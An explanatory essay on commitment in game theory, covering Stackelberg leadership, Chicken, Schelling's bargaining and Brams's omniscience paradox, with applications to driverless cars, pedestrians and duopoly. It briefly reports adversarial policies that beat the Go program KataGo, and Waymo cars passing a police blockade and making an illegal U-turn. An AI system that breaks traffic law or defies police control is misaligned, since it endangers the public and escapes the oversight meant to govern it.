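# When a fixed, predictable policy beats an adaptive opponent through commitment

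## Fixed players, adaptive players and the value of moving first

In game theory, commitment is a visible restriction that a player places on its own later choices, one that the opponent believes and that the player cannot undo in time. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations, called games, in which each participant's result depends on what the others do as well. The participants are called players, and the numbers that measure how well each player does are called payoffs. Commitment has a large literature because, oddly, a player who gives up options can end up with a higher payoff than one who keeps them all. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg gave the classic case, in which a firm sets its output before its rival does, and economists still name the whole family of models after him.

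It is odd that a fixed policy can beat an adaptive opponent, because flexibility normally wins. An adaptive player adjusts its play to what it observes or predicts of its opponent. A player with a fixed policy keeps to one way of playing, whatever it learns. The policy may be a fixed action, meaning the same move every time, or a fixed rule that maps the opponent's moves to replies. (*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019), however, counts as adaptive any strategy whose moves depend on the opponent's earlier ones, which would include a fixed rule of this kind.) An adaptive player can work out what a fixed one will do and choose its own moves accordingly.

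### Why fixed play usually loses

Suppose the winner of each round of rock-paper-scissors gains a point, the loser loses a point and a tie scores nothing. A player who always throws Rock loses a point a round to any opponent who notices and switches to Paper. A player who follows a fixed rule for responding to the opponent can do just as badly. If the rule is to throw whatever would have beaten the opponent's previous move, the player follows the opponent's Rock with Paper, and the opponent wins with Scissors. The player then throws Rock, the opponent wins with Paper, and the opponent can keep winning this way for as long as they play. Even a mild preference for one move can be exploited. Against someone who throws Rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, always throwing Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of a point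 per round.

A best response is the move that scores the most given what the other player does, so Paper is the best response to Rock. To avoid being exploited, a player needs a mixed strategy, which is a choice among moves by fixed probabilities (a pure strategy puts all the probability on one move). If a player throws Rock, Paper and Scissors with probability one third each, every reply scores zero on average. If both players do this, neither can gain by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The even mixture is also a fixed policy, so being fixed is not in itself a weakness. But it averages zero against any opponent, and Conitzer (2016) remarks in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that it is the wrong choice against a player who always throws Scissors, from whom an adaptive player would take a point every round.

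Very strong players are vulnerable in the same way. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of games, although it plays Go poorly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences, but newly trained attackers beat all of them and won 56% of games against KataGo's specially hardened network of May 2024. A redesigned network by Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, cut the original attack's success from 70.44% to 23.91% in a test on 24 games. However, that test used the old attacker, and Tseng and colleagues found that defences which stop an old attack fail against a new one.

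Rock-paper-scissors and Go are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An opponent in such a game can use what it learns about a player only to harm that player. In a general-sum game, both players can gain or both can lose. An opponent who considers only its own payoff may then choose a reply that also benefits the fixed player, and a fixed player who knows this can choose a policy that leads to that reply.

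### A game in which moving first pays

Conitzer's standard illustration of how commitment can help is a simple two-player game. The row player chooses Up or Down, the column player chooses Left or Right, and each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose both players choose at the same time. Up gives the row player a higher payoff than Down whether the column player chooses Left (1 against 0) or Right (3 against 2). The column player can work this out, so they expect Up and choose Left, which gives them 1 instead of the 0 from Right. Up and Left form the only Nash equilibrium, and each player gets 1.

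The combination of Down and Right is better for the row player and no worse for the column player, giving them 2 and 1 respectively. The players don't settle there because, if the column player chooses Right, the row player can get 3 by switching to Up.

Suppose the row player moves first, and the column player sees the move before responding. The row player, who can't change the move, is now the leader, and the column player is the follower. If the leader commits to Up, the follower goes Left and the leader gets 1, as before. If the leader commits to Down, the follower would get 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so the follower goes Right and the leader gets 2. Up would still give the leader more against any fixed choice by the follower, as it did in the simultaneous game, but committing to Down does better because it makes the follower switch from Left to Right.

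That is also why the leader must be unable to reverse its commitment. Suppose the row player only announces Down and remains free to change. Up is worth one unit more in either column, so the row player will want to play Up. The column player foresees this and goes Left despite the announcement. If it trusted the announcement and went Right, it would get 0 and the row player would get 3. An announcement is credible when the opponent believes it because the player who made it would choose to carry it out or has to. The row player would never choose to play Down here, so its announcement is credible only if an outside constraint, such as a contract, a machine or a move already made, prevents it from playing Up.

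### Committing to odds

The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Let *d* be the probability that the leader plays Down. The follower gets 1 − *d* from Left and *d* from Right, so Right is the better reply when *d* is above one half. The leader gets 1 − *d* if the follower plays Left and 3 − *d* if the follower plays Right.

| Probability of Down | Follower's payoff from Left | Follower's payoff from Right | Follower's reply | Leader's payoff |
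|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Left | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Left | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either | 2.5 or 0.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | Right | 2.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Right | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Right | 2 |

Committing to play Down too rarely is worse for the leader than not committing to it at all. At 40%, the leader gives up some payoff by playing Down, and the follower still plays Left. Just above one half, the follower switches to Right, and the leader's payoff jumps to almost 2.5. Playing Down more often than that lowers the leader's payoff, because the follower is already playing Right and Up is better for the leader.

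The follower must see the odds but not the outcome. Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixture differs from tossing a coin to decide which pure move to commit to. If the leader tosses a fair coin, shows the result and is bound by it, the follower answers Up with Left and Down with Right, and the leader averages 1.5. No such lottery can beat the 2 that the leader gets by simply committing to Down.

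The Stackelberg value of a game is the most that a leader can get by committing to one strategy, possibly mixed, to which the follower plays a best response. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, write it as a double maximum. Let *x* stand for the leader's mixed strategy, *j* for a move of the follower, *u*(*x*, *j*) for the leader's expected payoff, and BR(*x*) for the set of the follower's best responses to *x*. Then

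Stackelberg value = max over *x* of [ max over *j* in BR(*x*) of *u*(*x*, *j*) ].

The outer maximum is the leader's choice of strategy. The inner one is a convention that breaks ties between the follower's best replies in the leader's favor. Conitzer describes computing the value by taking each of the follower's moves in turn, finding the leader's best mixture among those that make the move a best response, and keeping the highest result. In the game above, Left is a best response when *d* is at most one half, and the leader's best payoff under that restriction is 1, at *d* = 0. Right is a best response when *d* is at least one half, and the leader's best payoff is then 2.5, at *d* = 0.5. The Stackelberg value is therefore 2.5.

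The convention about ties matters a lot here. At exactly one half, the follower gets 0.5 from either move, and if it goes Left, the leader gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. The best mixed commitment usually produces such a tie. As long as the follower strictly prefers its reply, a leader who is mixing can usually shift a little probability towards whichever move gives it a higher payoff against that reply, without changing the reply. The leader keeps gaining this way until the follower is indifferent between replies. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved a general version in *Pure or Unstable*. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from continuous distributions, then with probability one the best commitment is unique, and it is either a pure strategy to which the follower has a single best response, or a mixed strategy at which another of the follower's best responses would leave the leader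 worse off. They also showed that when the leader's payoffs can range widely, the best commitment is unlikely to be a mixed strategy with only a small drop at the tie.

The remedy is to commit to a mix slightly off the optimum. At 51% the leader gives up 0.01 and the follower strictly prefers Right. Whether that margin is enough depends on how reliably the follower picks its better option. A careless or resentful follower could still go Left, losing only 0.02 itself but taking 2 away from the leader. At 60% the follower would lose 0.2 by going Left, but the leader gives up a further 0.09 for this protection. Bulinski and colleagues likewise advise a leader with a mixed optimum to look for a more robust commitment near it.

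The follower gets 1 in the equilibrium, 1 when the leader commits to Down, and 0.5 when the leader commits to the even mixture. Committing to Down raises the total payoff by 1 compared with the equilibrium, without reducing either player's payoff. The even mixture raises the total by the same amount but also moves 0.5 from the follower to the leader. So a commitment can help the leader without hurting the follower, or it can help the leader partly at the follower's expense, and you can't tell which from the leader's payoff alone.

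### What commitment can add in general

The central result on how far this carries over to other games is that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir set it out in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) and published it in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010).

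The leader can commit to its own strategy in the equilibrium it likes best. By the definition of equilibrium, the follower's strategy there is a best response to that commitment. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, the leader therefore gets at least its payoff in that equilibrium, and another commitment may give it a higher one. In the game above, the leader can get 1 by committing to Up, but a different commitment gives it 2.5. If ties may go against the leader, its payoff can lie anywhere in an interval. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that this interval is still at least as good for the leader as the corresponding set of equilibrium payoffs, and that it shrinks to a single number in generic games (roughly, those without coincidences among the payoffs). In those games, the leader can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value even if every tie goes against it.

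In an equilibrium, each player's play must be best for that player given the other's. Commitment removes this requirement for the leader, so the leader can choose from a larger set of outcomes, and the best of these cannot be worse for the leader than the best equilibrium. Down and Right meet the follower's requirement and fail to be an equilibrium only because the leader would rather switch to Up. Conitzer makes this argument precise for correlated equilibria, a wider class in which a shared random signal recommends a move to each player and neither gains by disobeying. Removing the leader's constraints from the calculation of the leader's best correlated equilibrium gives exactly the calculation of the leader's best commitment, so commitment also does at least as well for the leader as any correlated equilibrium.

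In zero-sum games the advantage shrinks to nothing. There the follower's best response is the reply that hurts the leader most, so the leader's task is to find the mixture with the best worst case. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 settles what that is worth. With *x* and *y* for the two players' mixed strategies, *i* and *j* for their single moves, and *u* for the leader's payoff,

max over *x* of [ min over *j* of *u*(*x*, *j*) ] = min over *y* of [ max over *i* of *u*(*i*, *y*) ].

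In a zero-sum game, the most the leader can secure by revealing its odds before the opponent chooses equals the least to which the opponent could hold the leader if the opponent had to reveal its odds instead. This common number, the minimax value, is also what the leader gets in equilibrium. A rock-paper-scissors player who publishes the even mixture in advance neither gains nor loses by it. Commitment helps in the two-by-two game only because the players' interests partly coincide.

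So far the leader has been able to randomise. A leader who can commit only to pure moves can do worse than in equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, committing to any single throw gives the leader −1, while equilibrium play gives it 0. But if the leader plays a pure move in some equilibrium, it can commit to that move and do no worse than in that equilibrium, again provided that ties do not go against it.

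Sometimes the leader's best commitment is a single move, even when it could commit to a mixture. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), such a move and the follower's best response to it form a Nash equilibrium, at least in non-degenerate games, which exclude accidental ties. This follows from the shifting argument. If the leader had a better move against the follower's reply, it could mix in a little of that move without changing the reply, and so improve on the original commitment. Down fails this test in the two-by-two game because Up gives the leader a higher payoff against Right. Commitment can therefore select the leader's preferred equilibrium from among several, as in Chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other and each hopes the other will swerve, or it can reach an outcome that is not an equilibrium, as in the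 two-by-two game.

### What has to be true of the follower

All these results assume that the follower sees the commitment, believes the leader cannot undo it, and responds in its own interest. Whether each assumption is true is an empirical question, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

If the column player does not see that the row player has committed to Down, it plays Left, as it would in the simultaneous game. The row player then gets 0, which is less than it would have got without committing. A mixed commitment is harder to observe, because one move reveals very little about the probabilities behind it. The follower needs either a published rule that it can check or a long record of play. A learning algorithm that faces the same play round after round needs no announcement, because it can learn the commitment from its own payoffs.

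A column player can see the row player declare Down and still not believe it. If the column player expects a retreat to Up, it goes Left. A row player who was bluffing then retreats and gets 1, while one who is truly committed to Down gets 0. A genuine commitment that nobody believes is therefore worse for the row player than a bluff that nobody believes, so a player who can bind itself also needs a way to prove it has done so.

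A follower may also see the leader's commitment, believe it, and still go Left out of habit, error or spite, or because the leader misjudged the follower's payoffs. An opponent with a fixed policy of its own is not a follower in the relevant sense, however well informed it is, because the leader gains from commitment only if the other side is ready to adapt.

We can roughly quantify these risks in the two-by-two game. Let *q* be the probability that all three conditions hold, and suppose that the follower goes Left whenever one of them fails. A leader who plays Down with probability *d*, where *d* is above one half, then has an expected payoff of *q*(3 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*), which simplifies to 1 − *d* + 2*q*. The leader gets 1 without commitment, so committing is worthwhile when *q* is greater than *d*/2. Plain Down therefore requires *q* to be above one half, while the 51% mixture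 requires it to be only slightly above one quarter and gives the leader a higher payoff when the conditions hold. But *q* is unlikely to be the same for both, because a mixture is harder to observe than a single move, and because going Left lowers the follower's payoff by a full unit against plain Down but by almost nothing against the mixture.

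## The game of Chicken, from disabled steering wheels to driverless cars

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a straight road, and the first to swerve loses face. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, described it as a sport of irresponsible boys and compared it to the conduct of statesmen who risk nuclear war. Stanford's *Chicken*, an introduction to the game, gives the drivers these payoffs, with the row driver's first in each cell.

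| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If the other driver swerves, Straight yields 3 and Swerve yields 2. If the other goes straight, Swerve yields 1 and Straight yields 0. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other driver goes straight with probability *p*, Swerve yields 2 − *p* on average and Straight yields 3 − 3*p*. These are equal when *p* is one half, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver goes straight half the time. Each averages 1.5, and they crash one time in four.

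If one driver visibly commits to Straight, the other can get 1 by swerving or 0 by crashing. The other driver therefore swerves, and the committed driver gets 3. Unlike the leader who commits to Down in the earlier two-by-two game, the committed driver has no wish to change course once the other has responded. The commitment matters before that response, while the other driver is still approaching and a driver who could still steer would be tempted to swerve.

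The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described the best-known tactic for committing in Chicken in 1965. The driver gets into the car visibly drunk, puts on glasses too dark to see through and, once the car is moving fast, throws out the steering wheel. Kahn noted that this works only if the other driver is watching and hasn't also thrown out the wheel.

### Schelling's case for binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling first made the general argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He considered bargains where more for one side means less for the other, but both would rather settle than not. In one of his examples, two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver would rather back up than stay there forever, and each knows this about the other, so these facts don't determine who moves. A driver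 concedes when they expect the other not to, so each side needs to create that expectation. Schelling argued that it is easiest to convince people of things that are true, so a bargainer who wants to be believed when saying "I can't go any further" should make further concessions impossible.

He gives the example of a man who would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows he would pay more, so simply saying that $16,000 is his limit won't work. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet. His limit is now really $16,000, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract. The buyer then gets his price, unless the seller refuses out of spite.

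Schelling also points out that the seller could get around the bet by bargaining with the third party instead. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can threaten to sell at that price unless the third party accepts a modest sum to release the buyer. The buyer would do better to bet with so many people that the seller can't round them all up. Contractual commitments generally have this problem, but a driver with no steering wheel avoids it because there is no one who can undo the commitment in exchange for money.

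Schelling's other cases come from politics and industry. Union leaders who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would come back with much less than $2. The leaders then can't accept less even if they want to, because they would lose control of the members or lose their jobs. An American trade delegation has a firmer position if Congress has fixed the terms by law and evidently won't reconvene in time to change them. Schelling adds that an observer can seldom tell whether people use the tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident, so these cases are more useful as illustrations of his logic than as tests of it.

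The qualities we usually associate with a strong negotiator can be a handicap here. Schelling imagines a man who knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A calm and intelligent person would find it hard to make the same threat believable, because people would expect him to change his mind. A threat of mutual destruction is also useless against someone who can't understand it. Any of these tactics can also go too far. If union leaders bind themselves to a wage the company cannot pay, they get a strike that nobody can call off.

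### The price of a crash

A crash that pays 0 is only one unit worse than swerving, which is too mild a penalty. Suppose it pays −10 instead. Against a driver who goes straight with probability *p*, going straight now pays 3(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 3 − 13*p*, while swerving still pays 2 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/12. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in twelve and averages 23/12, or about 1.92, and they crash once in 144 games. Both drivers average more than before because the danger makes them go straight less often.

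Now let one driver commit to Straight, and let *e* be the probability that the other fails to yield, whether from missing the commitment, disbelieving it or preferring a crash to giving in. The committed driver expects

3(1 − *e*) − 10*e* = 3 − 13*e*,

which is more than 23/12 only if *e* is below 1/12. At an *e* of 5%, commitment pays 2.35 and is well worth having. At 10% it pays 1.7 and the driver would have done better to keep the wheel.

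The limit on *e* equals the probability of going straight in the mixed equilibrium, because a driver whose rival goes straight with that probability gets the same payoff from Straight as from Swerve. Commitment therefore helps exactly when seeing it makes the rival less likely to go straight than in that equilibrium. If the payoff from a crash is −*c*, the limit is 1/(2 + *c*), which is one half in the original game and about one in a thousand when *c* is 1,000. A worse crash also gives the rival a better reason to yield, so *e* should fall as *c* rises. Whether it falls fast enough depends on the source of *e*, since a worse crash does not deter a rival who isn't looking.

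Whether commitment is worthwhile also depends on what the driver would get without it. If both drivers would otherwise swerve and get 2 each, *e* must be below 1/13. A driver who expects to be the only one to swerve would otherwise get just 1, so commitment is worthwhile at a higher *e*, up to 2/13, or about 15%.

People do not reliably back down in the laboratory. Researchers at Nottingham's business school had pairs of volunteers play Chicken for cash, and 37% of players refused to yield in a single round, according to the University of Nottingham's *The long road to nowhere*. In the last stage of a four-round version with rising stakes, the figure was 79%. These players had not seen an opponent commit and risked only a little money, so 37% is not an estimate of *e*. But it is more than four times the limit of 1/12, so a commitment would have to persuade many more players to yield to be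 worthwhile.

### When both drivers commit

If both drivers throw away their steering wheels, they crash because neither can swerve. Schelling illustrates the same problem with a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter, where each letter binds its writer once signed. The buyer signs a final offer of $16,000 while the seller's final demand of $19,000 is already on its way. No sale is possible, although both would have gained from one.

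The risk of this ought to make people hesitate, and we can calculate by how much. Suppose each driver decides whether to throw away the wheel without seeing the other's choice. If neither does, they play the mixed equilibrium and get about 1.92 each on average. If only one does, that driver gets 3, and the other swerves and gets 1.

| | Keep the wheel | Throw it away |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the wheel** | 1.92, 1.92 | 1, 3 |
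| **Throw it away** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

When both drivers can commit, the game is Chicken again, with commitment in place of driving straight. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver throws away the wheel with probability 13/145, or about 9%, and has an average payoff of 1.83. The chance of a crash is 1.4%, twice what it was when nobody could commit. Giving both drivers the option to commit therefore makes both slightly worse off, even though the option is worth more than a full unit to a driver who alone has it.

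Being first removes the problem, provided the other side finds out in time. Schelling noticed that a bargainer whom messages cannot reach has an advantage too, as long as the other side knows this. Nothing the other side signs can deter someone who won't hear of it, so the other side has to be the one to hold back. (The same logic gives two players who can both bind themselves a reason to race, which is a particular worry with AI systems.)

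### Why a perfect predictor loses

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a 1983 book chapter, the political scientist Steven Brams sets an ordinary person against a superior being with what seems to be the greatest possible advantage, the ability to foresee the person's choice. The person knows about this ability. If the person swerves, the being will foresee it and go straight, since 3 is better than 2, and the person will get 1. If the person goes straight, the being will foresee that too and swerve, since 1 is better than a crash, and the person will get 3. So the person goes straight, and the omniscient being has to give way.

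A person who knows that their opponent in Chicken is a superior being with perfect foresight can be a leader in Stackelberg's sense without a contract or a broken steering wheel, because the being sees the person's choice before responding. The person's knowledge of this foresight hurts the being. Suppose a crash has a payoff of −10. If the person doesn't know about the foresight and plays the mixed equilibrium, the being answers each Swerve with Straight and each Straight with Swerve, and averages 2.83. Two ordinary drivers would average 1.92 each, while a being whose foresight is public knowledge gets 1. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, an omniscient player wins every round whether or not the opponent knows about the omniscience.

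The predictor does not have to be perfect. If it forecasts correctly with probability *a* and acts on its forecast, the person's expected payoff is 13*a* − 10 for going straight and 2 − *a* for swerving. Going straight is better when *a* exceeds 6/7, or about 86%.

Brams also counted the games that have this problem. There are 78 structurally different two-by-two games in which each player can rank the four outcomes strictly from best to worst. In six of them, including Chicken, a person who knows that the predictor is omniscient is guaranteed their best outcome, while the predictor gets an inferior one. In two more, the person can secure only their second-best outcome but still does better than the predictor. In those two games, both players would prefer a different outcome, but they cannot reach it because one of them is omniscient and the other knows it.

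He proposes changing the rules as a way out. In his theory of moves, the first choices only set a starting position. Either player may then switch, the other may switch in reply, and they keep alternating until one prefers to stay put. The players look ahead before they move, and they receive payoffs only for the position where they stop.

Suppose both drivers start with Swerve, at 2, 2, and the row driver considers switching to Straight, which would lead to 3, 1. The column driver would then also switch to Straight, giving 0, 0, expecting the row driver to retreat to Swerve and take 1 rather than stay at 0. Play would stop there, at 1, 3, because the column driver has the best possible outcome. The row driver foresees ending with 1 instead of 2, and so stays with Swerve. The same reasoning applies to the column driver, so mutual swerving is stable. Brams calls this a nonmyopic equilibrium.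 Starting with Straight no longer wins either. A driver at 3, 1 can see that the other is about to switch to Straight and force a retreat from 0, 0, and does better to switch to Swerve first and accept 2. The superior being therefore gets the compromise payoff of 2 instead of the loser's 1.

This resolution works only if the players can pass through the bottom right-hand cell and come out again. That might be possible in a strike or a blockade, where both sides suffer until one relents, but not after two cars have collided. The resolution also assumes that the person who chose Straight can still switch, which a driver with no steering wheel can't do. Brams has shown that foresight is harmless when nobody's first choice is final, but the paradox was about final choices. He seems to partly concede this in a note, where he suggests that we might regard the predictor's loss as what the predictor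 gives up to know the future.

Decision theorists encountered the same difficulty in a puzzle called "agent simulates predictor". Gram_Stone's *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* includes a version by Vladimir Slepnev, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein retold in 2015. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. One player is a human, and the other is a program that can simulate the human completely. The program follows updateless decision theory, a proposal in which an agent acts on the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. The human doesn't understand the program in detail but knows that it predicts very well, and so writes 9. The program foresees this and writes 1, because a dollar is better than nothing.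 Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that an agent should lose money by being better at prediction.

In the discussion below Gram_Stone's post, one reader identified the game as a relative of Chicken, and another wrote that a rock on the accelerator can beat any intelligent opponent at it. A third objected that a rock has no preferences and so can't win anything. That seems right, but the human in the number game does have preferences, and he gets $9. One reader also asked why the program doesn't rewrite itself to always write 9. It could, but for this to work the human would have to know. He reasons only from the program's reputation as a predictor and can't inspect it, so he would write 9 anyway and both would get nothing. He is like Schelling's bargainer whom no message can reach. To do better, the program would need to show the human its policy before he chooses, which requires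 communication rather than better prediction.

### Cars that always stop

Pedestrians and drivers play a version of Chicken whenever they meet at a crossing without a signal, since each wants to go first but both want to avoid a collision. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used the game to predict what will happen as driverless cars replace human drivers. Today pedestrians usually give way, even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. A driver's unreliability has the same effect as throwing away the steering wheel, although drivers don't choose it for that purpose, because pedestrians can't count on the driver to stop. A driverless car reliably follows the law and brakes for anyone in its path, so the best response for pedestrians who know this is to cross without waiting.

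The car's policy is fixed, everyone can learn it, and nobody doubts that the car will follow it. The policy meets every condition for a successful commitment, but the car still loses because it is committed to Swerve. In the table at the start of this section, a driver committed to Swerve gets 1, which is less than in the mixed equilibrium or any other outcome except a crash.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), his own summary for planners, Millard-Ball expects that people would cross in the middle of the block and cyclists would ride in the middle of the lane. Driverless cars might also cut in front of one another, since the other car would brake. Traffic in dense districts would slow down, and cities would have to choose between fencing pedestrians off and giving them the streets. He does not regard the second option as a bad result. Pedestrians would first have to be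 able to tell which cars drive themselves, a condition that The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* highlights from his paper. While most cars still have human drivers and the two kinds look alike, stepping out remains risky.

In the extreme case, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, a machine that yields to everybody never gets anywhere. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way for cars to avoid this, called Sequential Chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross. The model divides the distance into squares and the time into turns, and on each turn both simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Slowing down loses time, but if neither has given way by the time they meet, they crash, and both receive a much larger penalty.

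If the car is *y* squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian *x*, their choices lead to one of four new positions, and each position is the start of a smaller game of the same kind. Writing *v*(*y*, *x*) for the pair of payoffs that the two can expect from a position, *v*(*y*, *x*) is the equilibrium value of the two-by-two game

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
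| **Car fast** | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

A computer solves the small games nearest the crossing point first and works backwards. When the car and the pedestrian are equally far away and have equal costs, each should yield on each turn with a probability that starts low and rises towards one half as they get closer. The game ends when only one of them yields, and the other goes first. The probability that a player has yielded by a given turn approaches one but never reaches it, so a very small chance of a collision always remains. That chance gives the pedestrian a reason to yield sometimes.

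In the one-shot game, a small chance of going straight can be enough to make the other driver swerve. Suppose a crash scores −10 and a driver visibly commits to a one-in-ten chance of going straight. The other driver then does better by swerving (1.9) than by going straight (1.7). If the other driver swerves, the committed driver averages 2.1, compared with 3 under a full commitment. But if the other driver fails to yield one time in five, the partial commitment still averages 1.66, while the full one averages only 0.4.

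Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call it unethical to have a car deliberately hit people now and then, and note that the law might treat a death resulting from such a programming decision as murder. They observe that the mathematics works equally well with milder penalties, provided that the car imposes them more often. Under the limit of 1/(2 + *c*), the probability of the threatened penalty has to exceed one in twelve for a penalty of −10, and one in three for a penalty of −1. Camara and Fox mention horns and jets of water, but they prefer driving uncomfortably close. Even this has an unclear legal status, since engineers rarely design machines to inflict small harms on the public.

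Experiments on how people weigh lost time against collisions have given very different results in different settings. In the group's early experiments, volunteers played the model as a board game and then walked towards each other in a laboratory while a laser scanner tracked them. Only 11% of the walkers' moves departed from the model's best play, but the moves implied that a collision was about as bad as losing three seconds. When volunteers met a virtual car in a headset, their behaviour implied that they would accept almost any delay to avoid a collision.

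*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test with a real driverless vehicle. Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of a small one-seater, which used the model to choose between full and half speed. For safety, the vehicle never exceeded 0.2 metres a second, and the volunteers had to take small steps, which cut their usual walking speed by a factor of about 3.5. The closer the volunteers came, the more likely they were to have given way, much as the model predicts. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts. That figure is a poor guide to who would win on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle nearer after each pedestrian victory and further away after each defeat, which pushes the share towards 50%. The implied penalty for a collision was again only three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were reacting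 to the discomfort of a near miss, or that they trusted the passenger, who could stop the vehicle at any moment by releasing a handle.

The second explanation has some direct support. The passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the three volunteers involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without the handle. The vehicle's program could hold its course, but the passenger had to override it, and these volunteers treated the vehicle as a car that always stops.

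Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has moved away from unconditional politeness. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that its cars used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as someone else, and always let others in. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said it could not otherwise have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The cars now cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. A man on a crosswalk noticed one begin to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. Bindley saw another leave a four-way stop at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and police in San Bruno pulled one over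 for an illegal U-turn.

These changes mostly concern other vehicles and how long the cars wait. They make Waymo's fixed policy less generous without making it a threat. A car that sets off the moment a pedestrian is clear no longer waits longer than it needs to, but it still stops for the pedestrian, and someone who steps out in front of it can presumably still count on that.

Assertive driving is also risky when a car misjudges the situation. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video from San Francisco in which a Waymo tries to get around police cars that are holding back traffic. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services. It is unclear how much of this comes from bolder driving. By August 2026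 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 American cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes the trouble to situations the cars have no script for.

Waymo also reported to Bindley that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers do. The company needs the public to believe that figure, but pedestrians who believe it have good reason to step in front of its cars.

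## A firm that fixes its output before its rival

A driver in Chicken can only swerve or go straight, but a firm can vary the pressure on its rival by choosing how much to produce. In 1838, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot gave the first theory of a duopoly, a market with two sellers. In his model, each firm chooses its output while taking the other's as given, and the market settles when neither wants to change. Heinrich von Stackelberg disagreed in a 1934 German book, translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010). He argued that a firm that knows how its rival will respond can take that response into account when choosing its own output.

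### Six units instead of four

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs, and the price is 12 − *Q*, where *Q* is their combined output. If the firms make *q*₁ and *q*₂ units, the first earns *q*₁(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), and its best response to *q*₂ is to make (12 − *q*₂)/2. The second firm's best response has the same form. When they choose simultaneously, the only Nash equilibrium is for each to make 4 units. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

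If the first firm chooses its output *q*₁ first, and the second firm sees that choice, the second produces (12 − *q*₁)/2. The first firm's profit is then *q*₁(12 − *q*₁)/2.

| Leader's output | Follower's output | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

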